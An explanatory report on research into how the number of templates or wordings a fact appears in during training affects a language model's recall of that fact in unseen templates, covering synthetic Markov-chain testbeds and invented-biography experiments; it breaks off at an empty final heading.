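# How the diversity of training contexts affects whether a language model recalls facts in unseen templates

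## What does it mean for a model to recall a fact in an unseen template?

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a large body of writing, and in the process it stores facts about the world, such as birthplaces and capital cities, in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual recall means producing such a fact later from the weights alone, with no document in the prompt to copy it from. How well a model recalls a fact depends in part on whether the training text stated it in one kind of sentence or in many.

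Suppose the training text gives the birthplace of Mira Talbot, an invented person, in only one sentence, "Mira Talbot was born in Aarhus." After training, the model completes "Mira Talbot was born in" with "Aarhus", but it completes "Mira Talbot's birthplace is" with "London".

Failures like this are easy to produce. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) a small pretrained model on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then gave the right capital for 99.5% of the tested facts after "The capital of X is", for 3.9% after "X's capital is", and for none after the list entry "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training left that last figure at zero, so incomplete learning of the facts does not explain the failure. Some rewordings lowered accuracy only a little, to 88.5%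 after "The capital city of X is" and 98.7% after "I know that the capital of X is". Accuracy depended mostly on the few words just before the answer. Across sixteen prompts, it averaged 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did.

The training task makes such behaviour less strange than it looks. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training changes the weights so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, training drives down the loss

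L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

No term in this sum marks a token as part of a fact. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *Facts in Stats* that the model never receives labelled facts or any other signal that separates grammar from knowledge. For the Talbot sentence, the loss can fall equally far whether the weights link "Aarhus" to the whole string "Mira Talbot was born in" or to the person. The two solutions give different predictions only when the words around the name change.

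### Facts, templates and pairs

Experiments on recall separate a fact from the text around it. A fact consists of a source, which the prompt gives, and a target, which the model must supply. In "Mira Talbot was born in Aarhus", the source is Mira Talbot and the target is Aarhus. Where a person has several attributes, the source alone does not determine the target, so a relation such as "birthplace" has to be added. A template is a pattern of surrounding text with slots for the fact, such as "[person] was born in [city]". In the synthetic testbed of Behnia and colleagues, the surrounding text is instead made of meaningless tokens drawn according to statistical rules, with two positions reserved for the source and the target.

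Facts and templates form a grid. The one below has three invented people and three templates, and each cell shows whether that combination occurred in training.

| Fact | "… was born in …" | "… is a native of …" | "…'s birthplace is …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Talbot, Aarhus | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Jonas Pereira, Porto | unseen | seen | seen |
| Leila Brandt, Graz | seen | seen | unseen |

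Every row and every column contains at least one seen pair. The model has seen both Talbot and "is a native of" in training, but never together. Here, an unseen template is one that is new to a given fact, though the model may have seen it often with other facts. Recall in an unseen template means supplying the right target for an unseen pair, and factual accuracy is the share of these completions that are correct.

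Scoring rules vary in strictness. Behnia and colleagues have the model generate the second half of a sequence and count it as correct only if it contains the right target and no other fact token.

### Memorising a sentence and knowing a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as what a model retains from its training text once the content is "abstracted from the specific form" of that text. Memorisation stays tied to particular training text. A model that can reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised something, but it knows that Paris is the capital only if it can use the information in other contexts.

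Recalling a fact in an unseen template still requires memory. Nothing else in the training text implies that Talbot comes from Aarhus, so a model that answers correctly in any wording, other than by luck, must have stored the fact. Whether it can answer in new wording depends on whether it attached the fact to the person or only to a string of words. Zucchet and colleagues therefore describe knowledge as a form of memorisation that operates on meanings.

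Terminology varies across papers. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) use "verbatim memorization" to mean that a model, prompted with the beginning of a training text, reproduces the rest exactly. They use "factual memorization" to mean the ability to give the same content in quite different words, which they note is roughly what Zucchet and colleagues mean by knowledge.

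*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which researchers can apply to commercial models without access to their weights or training data. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets the fact right in at least one prompt that closely resembles the original source, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. On a set of 2,150 facts, the frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they were allowed to reason before answering, so the distinction still matters for large models. The second figure reflects more than sensitivity to wording, however, because two of the four questions also reverse the fact, as in asking who was born in Aarhus instead of where Talbot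 was born, which is a different problem from rewording the original question.

### Three tests that differ in difficulty

Researchers have tested recall "in a new context" in quite different ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

The mildest test pairs a person with a template that the model has seen only with other people, as in the prompt "Mira Talbot is a native of". Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 templates for each attribute. For each individual, they used 20 in training and kept five for evaluation, and the split differed between individuals. A template withheld for Talbot therefore appeared in training for most other people, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain a failure. Every template puts the name and the kind of attribute before the value, because otherwise even a model with perfect knowledge would have to guess. Zucchet and colleagues also calculated the best loss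 that a model could reach by learning only how common each value is, so a lower loss requires information about individuals.

Recall is harder when the model learns a fact from statements, the storage text, and must then answer a new question such as "Which city was Mira Talbot born in?" Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still be unable to answer the corresponding question. With a model trained on the internet, nobody can be sure whether a correct answer came from a biography or from an earlier copy of the question. They therefore invented a population of 100,000 people and trained models from scratch on their biographies. The model learns everyone's biography, practises questions about some of the people, and is then tested on questions about the rest. Without the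 practice, a wrong answer might show only that the model had not learned how to respond to questions. The list prompt that Jang and colleagues used is a more severe test, because no fact appeared in that form during their fine-tuning.

The label "out-of-distribution" refers to different tests in different papers. *Facts in Stats* uses it for unseen combinations of a fact and a template, while Allen-Zhu and Li use it for questions about people who did not appear in the practice questions. Two accuracies reported under this label may therefore be largely unrelated.

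The hardest test requires the model to use the fact, for example to answer whether Talbot, who was born in October, was born in an even month. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that small models trained on the biographies failed at such questions unless they first wrote out the month, even when they could name everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy. A poor score on this test is therefore weak evidence about recall. A correct answer may also depend on knowledge that the new training did not supply. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a pretrained model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" that correctly answers "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. The link from Tokyo to Japanese was presumably in the weights before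 fine-tuning.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) separates recalling a fact from using it by grading the same answers twice. One of its invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model is asked whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. It passes the lenient grading if it just states the melting behaviour, but passes the strict grading only if it concludes that the vessel would melt. When the training text had only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points above strict accuracy, so in many cases the model could state the fact but not apply it.

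In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data of an existing model. They then tested the model on an exact sentence from the passages, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that combined several sentences. The probability of the right words rose most for the exact sentence and least for the combination, which fits the order of difficulty given here. But each paraphrase was a one-off rewording of a single sentence, not a template the model had practised with other facts, so the paraphrase test falls somewhere between the unseen pair and the new format.

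### Exposure and context diversity

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, whatever its wording. One pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, observe that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States a thousand times. Context diversity is the number of different templates in which the fact occurs.

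Suppose one training set contains 100 copies of "Mira Talbot was born in Aarhus" and another contains ten copies of each of ten differently worded sentences that state this fact. Talbot's birthplace has 100 exposures in both sets, but the context diversity is one in the first and ten in the second. If the model trained on the second set recalls the fact better in new templates, the improvement is due to diversity. If the experimenter instead kept the 100 copies and added 100 copies of each of nine new sentences, exposure would grow tenfold along with diversity, and either could explain an improvement.

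Behnia and colleagues designed their testbed around this problem. They set a diversity level, which is the share of all templates in which each fact appears. Individual facts and individual templates occur about equally often at every level, so only their combinations change. With ten templates, each fact appears in one template at a level of 0.1 and in nine at a level of 0.9.

Chang and colleagues also held exposure constant, showing a model either the same passage ten times or ten paraphrases of it. Repeating the passage raised the probability of the right words more at first, but that gain faded faster, and the two conditions ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, the gap in probability between the exact sentence and its rewording almost disappeared.

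Whether another exposure to a text helps can depend on whether the text is reworded. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a text unchanged improved performance up to about 20 exposures and then sharply reduced it, while paraphrases continued to improve it up to about 40. This held only for models with at least seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). In a model with one billion, paraphrasing was slightly harmful. Results on probes of single facts were somewhat different, and the benefit of paraphrasing there also depended on how much text the model processed between weight updates.

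### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. Four parts of a transformer matter later in this report, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains them accessibly.

The embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, without regard to the words around it. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions into the vector at the current position. This is how "bank" comes to mean a riverbank when "mud" and "fish" come before it. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs, work on one position at a time and hold much of what the model has stored about the world. The unembedding layer converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

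*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) traces an idealised case of recall, the completion of "Michael Jordan plays", through these parts. The following account applies that route to Talbot and adds details that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier research. Attention combines "Mira" and "Talbot" at the last token of the name. Feed-forward layers respond to that combination by adding stored information about the person to the vector there. Because the prompt contains "born in", a later attention layer picks out the birthplace and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the unembedding layer gives "Aarhus" the highest score. On this route, the words of the template only determine which of Talbot's attributes the model retrieves.

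## What happens to recall as each fact is paired with more templates?

In ordinary text, a phrase such as "was born in" follows English grammar, signals that a birthplace is coming, and may occur more often with some people than with others. Adding a new wording changes all of these at once, so Behnia and colleagues replaced English with an artificial language in which they could set the facts, the surrounding text and the pairing of the two separately. A first version of this testbed appeared in *Stats or Facts*, a workshop paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The full study followed as a preprint in October 2025 and appeared at ICML in 2026 with the same findings in its abstract.

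### The artificial language

The facts are 100 randomly matched pairs of tokens (aₖ, bₖ), where aₖ is the source and bₖ is the target. One can think of a₁ as "Mira Talbot" and b₁ as "Aarhus".

A Markov chain generates the surrounding text, or filler, from only three other tokens, written here as x, y and z. In the simplest kind of Markov chain, the probability of each token depends only on the token before it, and a transition matrix lists these probabilities. One row might specify that x is followed by y 70% of the time, by z 20% and by another x 10%. Different matrices produce text with different patterns, much as two genres of writing favour different sequences of words.

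A template combines a transition matrix Pₙ with two slots, at positions iₙ and jₙ. Every sequence is 50 tokens long, with the source slot in the first half and the target slot in the second. To make a training sequence, a program picks a template and a fact, places the source and the target in their slots, and fills the other 48 positions from the Markov chain. Shortened to ten tokens, with slots at positions 3 and 8, a sequence about Talbot might be:

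x y [Talbot] y z z x [Aarhus] y x

Behnia and colleagues used ten templates and tested three contextual structures, in which the templates differ in their filler, in the positions of their slots, or in both.

| Contextual structure | Label in the paper | Transition matrices | Pairs of slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positions vary | MC1Pos10 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the filler varies | MC10Pos1 | 10 | 1 |
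| Both vary | MC10Pos10 | 10 | 10 |

If only the positions of the source and target vary, the filler looks alike in every template, and the model has to infer the target's position from the source's. If only the filler varies, the target's position is fixed, but the model has to recognise which of ten Markov chains generated the filler in order to continue it. Ordinary language is closest to the case where both vary, since two sentences that state the same fact usually differ in their wording and in where they put the name and the answer.

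### Setting the diversity level

An exposure matrix **M**, with one row per template and one column per fact, controls which pairs occur in training. The entry M[n, k] is 1 if fact k occurs in template n and 0 if the researchers withheld that pair. The diversity level is the share of ones in a fact's column, which is the same for every fact:

DIV = (1/N) Σₙ M[n, k], with N = 10 templates.

Ten templates and 100 facts make 1,000 possible pairs. At a DIV of 0.3, each fact occurs in three templates, so 300 pairs are seen and 700 are unseen. The Talbot fact might occur in templates 2, 5 and 9, and another fact in templates 1, 5 and 8. In the test, the model must supply "Aarhus" in the seven templates where the Talbot fact never occurred.

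The following table shows how the grid changes with DIV. The exposure counts are calculated from 30,000 training steps of 64 sequences each, assuming all seen pairs occur equally often.

| DIV | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Facts per template (average) | Exposures per fact | Exposures per seen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 700 | 30 | 19,200 | 6,400 |
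| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 19,200 | 3,840 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 19,200 | about 2,130 |

Each fact appears in about 1% of the training sequences at every DIV, so the number of exposures per fact stays constant. Each template appears in about 10% of the sequences, also at every DIV.

In the last column, however, the number of exposures to each seen pair falls ninefold as DIV rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that learned each pair separately would need about nine times as long to learn them all at a DIV of 0.9.

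### Scoring a completion

In each test, the model receives the first 25 tokens of a new sequence, including the source, and generates the other 25. Behnia and colleagues grade the whole completion. They note that the closest earlier design surrounded the facts with uniformly random noise and trained the model only to predict the target. Such a model has no grammar to learn, so the design cannot show whether it knows a fact but has lost the grammar, or the reverse.

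In the formulas below, T is the sequence length, x̂ₜ is the token the model generates at position t, V_K is the set of 200 fact tokens, and V_D is the set of three filler tokens. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Factual accuracy records whether the right target is the only fact token in the completion:

Acc_fact = 1[{x̂ₜ : t > T/2} ∩ V_K = {bₖ}].

Position accuracy records whether the model puts fact tokens and filler tokens in the right places, whichever tokens they are:

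Acc_pos = ½ ( 1[x̂ⱼ ∈ V_K] + (1/(T/2 − 1)) Σ 1[x̂ₜ ∈ V_D] ),

where j is the template's target slot and the sum runs over the other 24 positions in the second half. Half of the score depends on the presence of some fact token in the target slot, even a wrong one. The other half is the share of the remaining positions that hold filler.

Statistical loss measures how well the model continues the filler:

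Loss_stat = (1/|G|) Σ KL(p̃ₜ ‖ p*ₜ).

Here, G is the set of positions at which the model generated filler, p̃ₜ holds the model's probabilities for the three filler tokens, and p*ₜ holds the true probabilities from the template's transition matrix. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they agree. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model gives each token a probability of one third, the divergence is about 0.51.

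A model can have a high factual accuracy while putting the target in the wrong place. For example, if it produces "Aarhus" one position too early and filler everywhere else, its factual accuracy is 1, but its position accuracy is ½ × (0 + 23/24), or about 0.48. A position accuracy near 50% is a poor result, because a model that produces nothing but filler has a position accuracy of 0.5 and a factual accuracy of 0.

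### Recall of seen and unseen pairs

In the main experiments, Behnia and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch with the standard next-token loss, at levels of DIV from 0.1 to 0.9. They repeated the series three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Within each series, only the exposure matrix changed, while the facts, templates and initial weights stayed the same.

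The program generated new filler for every training sequence, so sequences practically never repeated. In the fine-tuning experiment on fictional capitals, by contrast, the same sentence frame recurred word for word. A model in the testbed cannot attach "Aarhus" to a fixed string, so if it fails on unseen pairs, it must have attached the fact to something more general about the template, such as the statistics of the filler or the position of the source.

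The model always reached perfect recall on seen pairs if it was trained for long enough. Greater diversity only slowed this, with factual accuracy rising more gradually at a DIV of 0.9 than at lower levels.

For unseen pairs, the effect of diversity depended on which parts of the context varied. When only the positions varied, a DIV of 0.2 or less led to severe factual errors, while high diversity slowed learning modestly. When only the filler varied, factual accuracy still became high at low diversity, but slightly later. When both varied, recall failed at low diversity and developed slowly at high diversity.

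Behnia and colleagues attribute the mild result for varying filler to the fixed slots, which give the model a strong cue in every template. The source is always at one position and the target at another, so a procedure that finds them in one template also works in the other nine. But when positions vary and DIV is 0.1, the Talbot token always appears at the same position in training, so the model can only learn what to do with it elsewhere by analogy with other facts.

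The number of contexts a fact must appear in to be recalled in unseen templates depends on how the contexts differ. With ten templates that each used a distinct kind of filler, the model could recall facts even when each had occurred in only one template. Variation in the fact's position caused the severe failures.

A model that fails in these experiments may still know something about the unseen pairs. In the structure where both aspects vary, with a DIV of 0.1, the model's factual accuracy on unseen pairs was 47.6% after 10,000 steps, compared with 1% for choosing one of the 100 targets at random. So the model had learned something about the source and target that carried over to other templates, but not reliably. The same kind of training leads to nearly perfect recall on seen pairs.

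Position accuracy in the same test was 54.5%, barely above the 50% that a model would score by producing only filler. The two figures suggest that the model often produced the right target in the wrong place. In such cases it connected Talbot with Aarhus in an unfamiliar template but got the sentence structure wrong. A score that required the right target in the right slot would probably make the failure at low diversity look considerably worse.

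### The best level depends on the training budget

Behnia and colleagues compared factual accuracy across levels of DIV at roughly 3,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps to see how long training has to last before diversity improves recall. At 3,000 steps, intermediate levels gave the best recall on unseen pairs. At these levels, each fact had occurred in enough templates for the model to separate it from the surrounding text, but not in so many that learning stalled. By 4,000 steps, the models with high diversity were improving, and by 16,000 they had made up for their slow start. Models trained at the lowest levels improved little with further training, except where the slots were fixed.

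By 3,000 steps, the model had seen each fact about 1,900 times at every DIV. All of these exposures were in a single template at a DIV of 0.1, while at 0.9 they were spread over nine templates, with about 210 in each. If the model had separated facts from templates from the start, this spread would not have affected how fast it learned. The slow start at high diversity therefore suggests that early learning depends partly on the particular pairing of fact and template. Behnia and colleagues trace the slowdown to the training of the unembedding layer.

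Accuracy on seen pairs helps distinguish two kinds of poor recall on unseen pairs. At low diversity, the model recalls seen pairs nearly perfectly but unseen pairs poorly, so it has learned its training data in a way that does not generalize to new pairings. Early in training at high diversity, it recalls both poorly, so it has not learned the facts yet. An experimenter who measured only unseen pairs might confuse the two problems, but longer training solves only the second.

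The trade-off also means that a short experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion about diversity. At 3,000 steps, nine templates per fact were worse than an intermediate number, but by 16,000 steps the disadvantage had disappeared. Chang and colleagues also saw an early advantage of repetition over paraphrase fade, though their measurements included forgetting after the passages had stopped appearing, which the testbed does not study.

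The exact step counts mean little outside this setting, because even the earliest comparison comes after the model has seen every fact nearly 2,000 times, and many facts in real training text appear far less often. The order of events is more likely to carry over. A model trained with low diversity quickly succeeds on familiar pairs of facts and templates, while one trained with high diversity takes longer but succeeds on unseen pairs too.

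### Failures in grammar and position

Low diversity can also make the model continue the filler with the wrong statistics. *Stats or Facts* had already reported that low diversity could ruin factual recall, the filler statistics, or both, depending on the contextual structure. The larger study finds the same three outcomes. If only the positions vary, the model fails to recall facts in unseen pairs but continues the filler correctly, because all the templates share one Markov chain. If only the filler varies, the model recalls the facts but gets the filler statistics wrong. If both vary, it fails to recall the facts and also gets the filler statistics wrong.

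At a DIV of 0.1, each source token occurs with only one template, so the model can learn which filler to produce from the source token, without working out the statistics of the filler in the prompt. Both methods give the right answer for seen pairs. In an unseen pair, however, the source token is associated with one Markov chain and the preceding filler with another. A model that relies on the source token continues the wrong chain, and so loses the grammar of a template that it has seen thousands of times. In English, the equivalent would be a model that had seen the name Talbot only in legal documents and switched to legal prose whenever the name appeared in a letter.

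The same reasoning applies to positions. If each fact has only occurred with one pair of slots, the source token predicts where the target belongs, but wrongly in most other templates. That would explain the position accuracy of 54.5% in the structure where both aspects vary. Statistical loss in that test was 0.74, where a perfect continuation would score zero.

These failures in grammar and position are evidence against the view that a model stores facts and language separately and that low diversity damages only the stored facts. The template can influence which fact the model produces, and the model can also continue the template differently depending on the fact. A test that scores only the answer misses this second effect.

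### How the two kinds of learning affect each other

The filler and the facts also compete while the model is learning them. To study this, Behnia and colleagues fixed DIV at 0.8, where the model can learn everything given enough time, and made each part of the task harder in turn. They compared 3 filler tokens with 25, 10 facts with 100, and sequences of 50 tokens with sequences of 100. They also changed the order of the Markov chain, which is the number of preceding tokens that affect the next one (none in a chain of order 0, two in a chain of order 2).

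For these comparisons, they replaced the two accuracies with smoother measures based on the model's probabilities. The factual version is

Loss_fact = −log p̂ⱼ(bₖ),

where p̂ⱼ(bₖ) is the probability that the model gives to the right target at the target slot. It can fall steadily while the most probable token is still wrong, so it shows progress that factual accuracy would miss. The positional version measures how much probability the model puts on fact tokens in the target slot and on filler tokens everywhere else.

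The model learned the position of a fact before it learned which fact belonged there. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar order in their biographies, where the model first narrowed its predictions to the right kind of word and only later connected the value with the person. Between these stages, the model produces a well-formed sequence with the wrong target, which in English would be a fluent false statement. *Stats or Facts* also reports both learning in stages and hallucination (confident false output).

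Because the stages come in this order, anything that makes the slots harder to find also delays learning of the facts. Doubling the sequence length generally slowed the learning of positions and often slowed factual learning even more. An exception was the setting with 10 facts and 25 filler tokens, where the two vocabularies were similar in size and the model found the slots quickly even in long sequences.

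More complex filler slowed the learning of facts, even when the facts stayed the same. Going from 3 filler tokens to 25 raises the number of probabilities in a first-order transition matrix from 9 to 625, and the model took longer to learn both the facts and the filler. Adding more facts also slowed the learning of filler, but the effect was weaker. Longer sequences slightly sped up the learning of filler, probably because each one contains more examples of which token follows which.

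Adding templates to a training set usually gives the model more grammar to learn along with the new pairings of facts and templates, and in the testbed harder grammar alone can delay recall. Raising DIV in the main comparison adds no new grammar, because all ten templates are present at every level. A researcher who paraphrases real text usually cannot add pairings without also adding grammar.

### New combinations of familiar parts

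An unseen pair of fact and template still uses a complete template that appeared in training with other facts. Where templates vary in both their Markov chain and their slots, Behnia and colleagues could set a harder test by combining the chain of one template with the slots of another. Ten chains and ten pairs of slots form 100 combinations. Training uses ten of them, which leaves 90 new templates. Both parts of each new template appear in training, but never together.

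Diversity affected recall much as before. Factual accuracy was extremely poor at low DIV. Intermediate DIV gave the best results midway through training, and high DIV caught up later. All the scores were lower than for ordinary unseen pairs, which suggests that the model needs even longer training to handle entirely new combinations. Position accuracy dropped sharply at low DIV but otherwise changed little.

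Performance on the filler suffered most. Raising DIV gives the model more combinations of facts and templates, but each Markov chain still occurs with the same pair of slots throughout training, so the model can treat the chain and its slots as a unit. Seeing more combinations of facts and templates did not teach the model that a chain's slots could vary too, which may be why greater diversity among facts helped less here.

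### Larger and smaller models

Behnia and colleagues tested whether a larger model can do without varied contexts by repeating the main experiments with transformers of one, four and ten layers. They used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one tenth of that in the main runs, so step counts are not directly comparable between the two sets of experiments.

Depth mainly affected how quickly the models learned. After any given number of training steps, the ten-layer model was the most accurate, followed by the four-layer model and then the one-layer model. In all three, very low diversity caused recall to fail, moderate diversity gave the best results after training of intermediate length, and high diversity gave the best results only after long training.

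In the larger models, position accuracy slowly improved even at low DIV, but factual recall still failed at the lowest levels at every depth. Lack of capacity does not explain this failure, because even the smallest models could recall facts in unseen pairs when they had trained on varied data. Behnia and colleagues argue that good solutions still exist at low diversity, but that the low diversity prevents training from finding them. Ten layers is still very small by the standards of current language models, and all the models in the comparison learned from the same tiny artificial language. The comparison therefore gives no direct evidence about models thousands of times larger, which have also learned ordinary paraphrase from earlier training.

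### What the artificial language leaves out

Behnia and colleagues deliberately kept the testbed small and present it as a controlled baseline for more realistic studies. Every source and target is a single token, whereas real names and answers often take several. All facts are equally common, as are all templates, whereas on the web a few facts appear very often and most are rare. The templates' filler has no meaning, so no template is a natural paraphrase of another.

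The testbed also has no relations. Each source has exactly one target, so a perfect model could ignore the template when choosing the answer. It would need the template only to place the target and continue the filler. In ordinary language, such a model could not distinguish a prompt for Talbot's birthplace from one for Talbot's occupation.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, put relations back into a similar artificial language. Deora and coauthor Thrampoulidis had also worked on the original testbed. Each of the 256 subjects has eight attributes, and each type of attribute has its own Markov chain. A subject might be the Parthenon, with its country and year of construction among the attributes. 80 tokens of filler follow the subject, and only the statistics of that filler indicate which attribute should come next. A two-layer model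 learned to predict the right type of attribute first, and later the exact attribute.

Here, the model must use the surrounding text to do well. Recall improved when Vasudeva and colleagues made the filler longer or made the statistics for different attribute types easier to tell apart. They call the distance between those statistics "Div", which is unrelated to the diversity level in the earlier testbed. A good template in this setting must differ clearly from the templates for other attributes.

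The model also depended heavily on that signal. In another test, the researchers removed the filler and gave the model a list of examples, such as Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, followed by the Parthenon alone. The examples imply that the missing attribute is a country, but the model's accuracy was close to zero, although it had learned the facts. This test requires more than recall in an unseen template, because the model must also infer the relation from the examples. Vasudeva and colleagues also did not vary how many templates carried each fact, so their work shows why relations matter, but not whether adding relations to the original testbed would make the failures at low diversity milder or more severe.

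The main experiments also do not show whether recall depends on the number of templates in which a fact occurs or on the share of all templates. With ten templates, a DIV of 0.2 means that each fact occurs in two templates, which is also 20% of them. A handful of wordings could be enough if the number matters, however many others exist. But if the share matters, then in a language with 1,000 ways to state a birthplace, a fact that occurred in 200 of them might still be hard to recall in the rest.

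## Does a fact need many wordings or only a few?

In the experiments that began this line of research, a model that had read about five wordings of each fact, a tenth of a pool of about 50, answered 96.6% of questions correctly. In the artificial language, a tenth of the templates was too few, except where the slots were fixed. The contrast suggests that the number of wordings matters more than their share of the pool, but the two sets of experiments also differ in how they order the facts, train the model and test it.

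### The biography data

Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, uses 100,000 invented people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew the first five independently and at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The city of work is always where the employer has its headquarters.

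A biography gives these attributes in six sentences. For each sentence, the program picked a template from a set of 46 to 52, depending on the attribute. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

The researchers trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half the population, such as "What is the birth city of Mira Talbot?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

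Training lasted equally long in every version, and the model trained on biographies of each person about 540 times. If a person had five different biographies, the model trained on each about 108 times, rather than on a single one 540 times. As in the artificial language, diversity rose while the number of exposures per fact stayed the same.

Later researchers have reused the biographies for other purposes. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), for example, uses populations of 20,000 to 100,000 to study models that run their input through the same layers several times.

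### New wordings and new orders

Allen-Zhu and Li varied sentence wording and sentence order separately. The number of wordings in the table is approximate because the program sometimes picked the same template twice for one person.

| Biographies per person | Wordings per fact | Order of sentences | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | Standard | 9.7% |
| One | 1 | Shuffled once | 4.4% |
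| Five | about 5 | Standard | 41% |
| Five | 1 | Shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five | about 5 | Shuffled in each biography | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had learned its training text, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to answer the practice questions almost perfectly, but it still failed on questions about the other half of the population. Forgetting during fine-tuning does not explain this, because a method that leaves the original weights in place and adds only small updates helped very little. A model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

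Even the 9.7% average overstates how well the model recalled facts. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, and a model could get 13.7% of work cities right by always answering New York. Those two figures alone would produce an average of 7.8% if every other answer were wrong.

The exception for birth dates suggests the cause. In the standard order, the date comes straight after the name, so the model must predict it from the name alone. By the time the model reaches the employer, it has also read the date of birth, birth city, university and major. Fewer than 1% of the people share both a birth date and a birth city with someone else, so the two together identify a person nearly as well as the name does. The model can learn that whoever was born in Aarhus on a certain day works for a certain company, without connecting the company to Talbot. This lets it complete the biography but doesn't help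 it answer a question that gives only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", and their probes of the model's internal state support the explanation.

Five new wordings in the standard order don't remove the shortcut, because the date and city still come before the employer every time. Shuffling the sentences five times disrupts it, because the employer may come first in one biography and fourth in another, and only the name comes before it in all five. Shuffling raised accuracy to 70%, although the shuffled biographies contained no new sentences.

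How many contexts a fact has had therefore depends on what counts as a context. If only the sentence stating the fact counts, the shuffled biographies give each fact one context and the reworded ones give it five, yet the shuffled ones led to better recall. If the surrounding text counts too, both give each fact about five contexts, and changing the order improved recall more than changing the wording. The two changes also complement each other, since neither alone came close to the 96.6% reached with both.

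A single shuffle lowered accuracy because it varies the order of facts between people but still gives each person one fixed text. Talbot's biography might begin with her employer, for example, and Jonas Pereira's with his university. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that this makes the facts harder to extract. A likely reason is that the date of birth now comes right after the name for only about one person in six. For the others, the model can again predict it from the attributes that come earlier. The probe results fit this account. With the standard order, everyone's birth month could be read from the model's state just after the name, but with a single shuffle only 26% could.

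With five shuffles, an attribute has about a 60% chance of coming directly after the name at least once, compared with 17% for one shuffle. But this placement cannot fully explain the improvement, because the chance is also 60% in the version with new wordings, where the model answered nearly everything.

Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy to about 40%, roughly as much as five English wordings in the standard order. Repeating the person's full name in every sentence improved recall too, which fits the idea that the difficulty is in connecting each attribute to the name.

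### Fewer templates, with and without shuffling

Zucchet and colleagues tested the effects of wording and sentence order using the templates they had withheld for each person, without questions. They usually trained on 20 of the 25 templates per person. In a separate comparison, they reduced that number to 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 and trained models with the sentences in random or fixed order.

Random order was again crucial. The model also needed some variety in wording, but the researchers do not conclude that it needed many templates. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so small differences, such as between four templates and eight, would mean little.

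Their shuffling is more thorough than Allen-Zhu and Li's. The program writes a new biography each time a person comes up, so the facts appear in a new random order instead of one of the same five. But there are far fewer exposures, about 32 biographies per person at the default settings.

It is surprising that order mattered so much, because every sentence repeats the full name, so the model never needs an earlier sentence to identify the person. Keeping the name close to the attribute was apparently not enough, perhaps because a fixed order still lets the model predict each attribute from the ones before it.

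The comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of training templates from the effect of their share of the pool. The pool stayed at 25 templates, so going from one training template to 16 also raised the share from 4% to 64%. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the pool's size, but they still believe the model needs variety across the whole dataset to learn robustly.

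### Number or share

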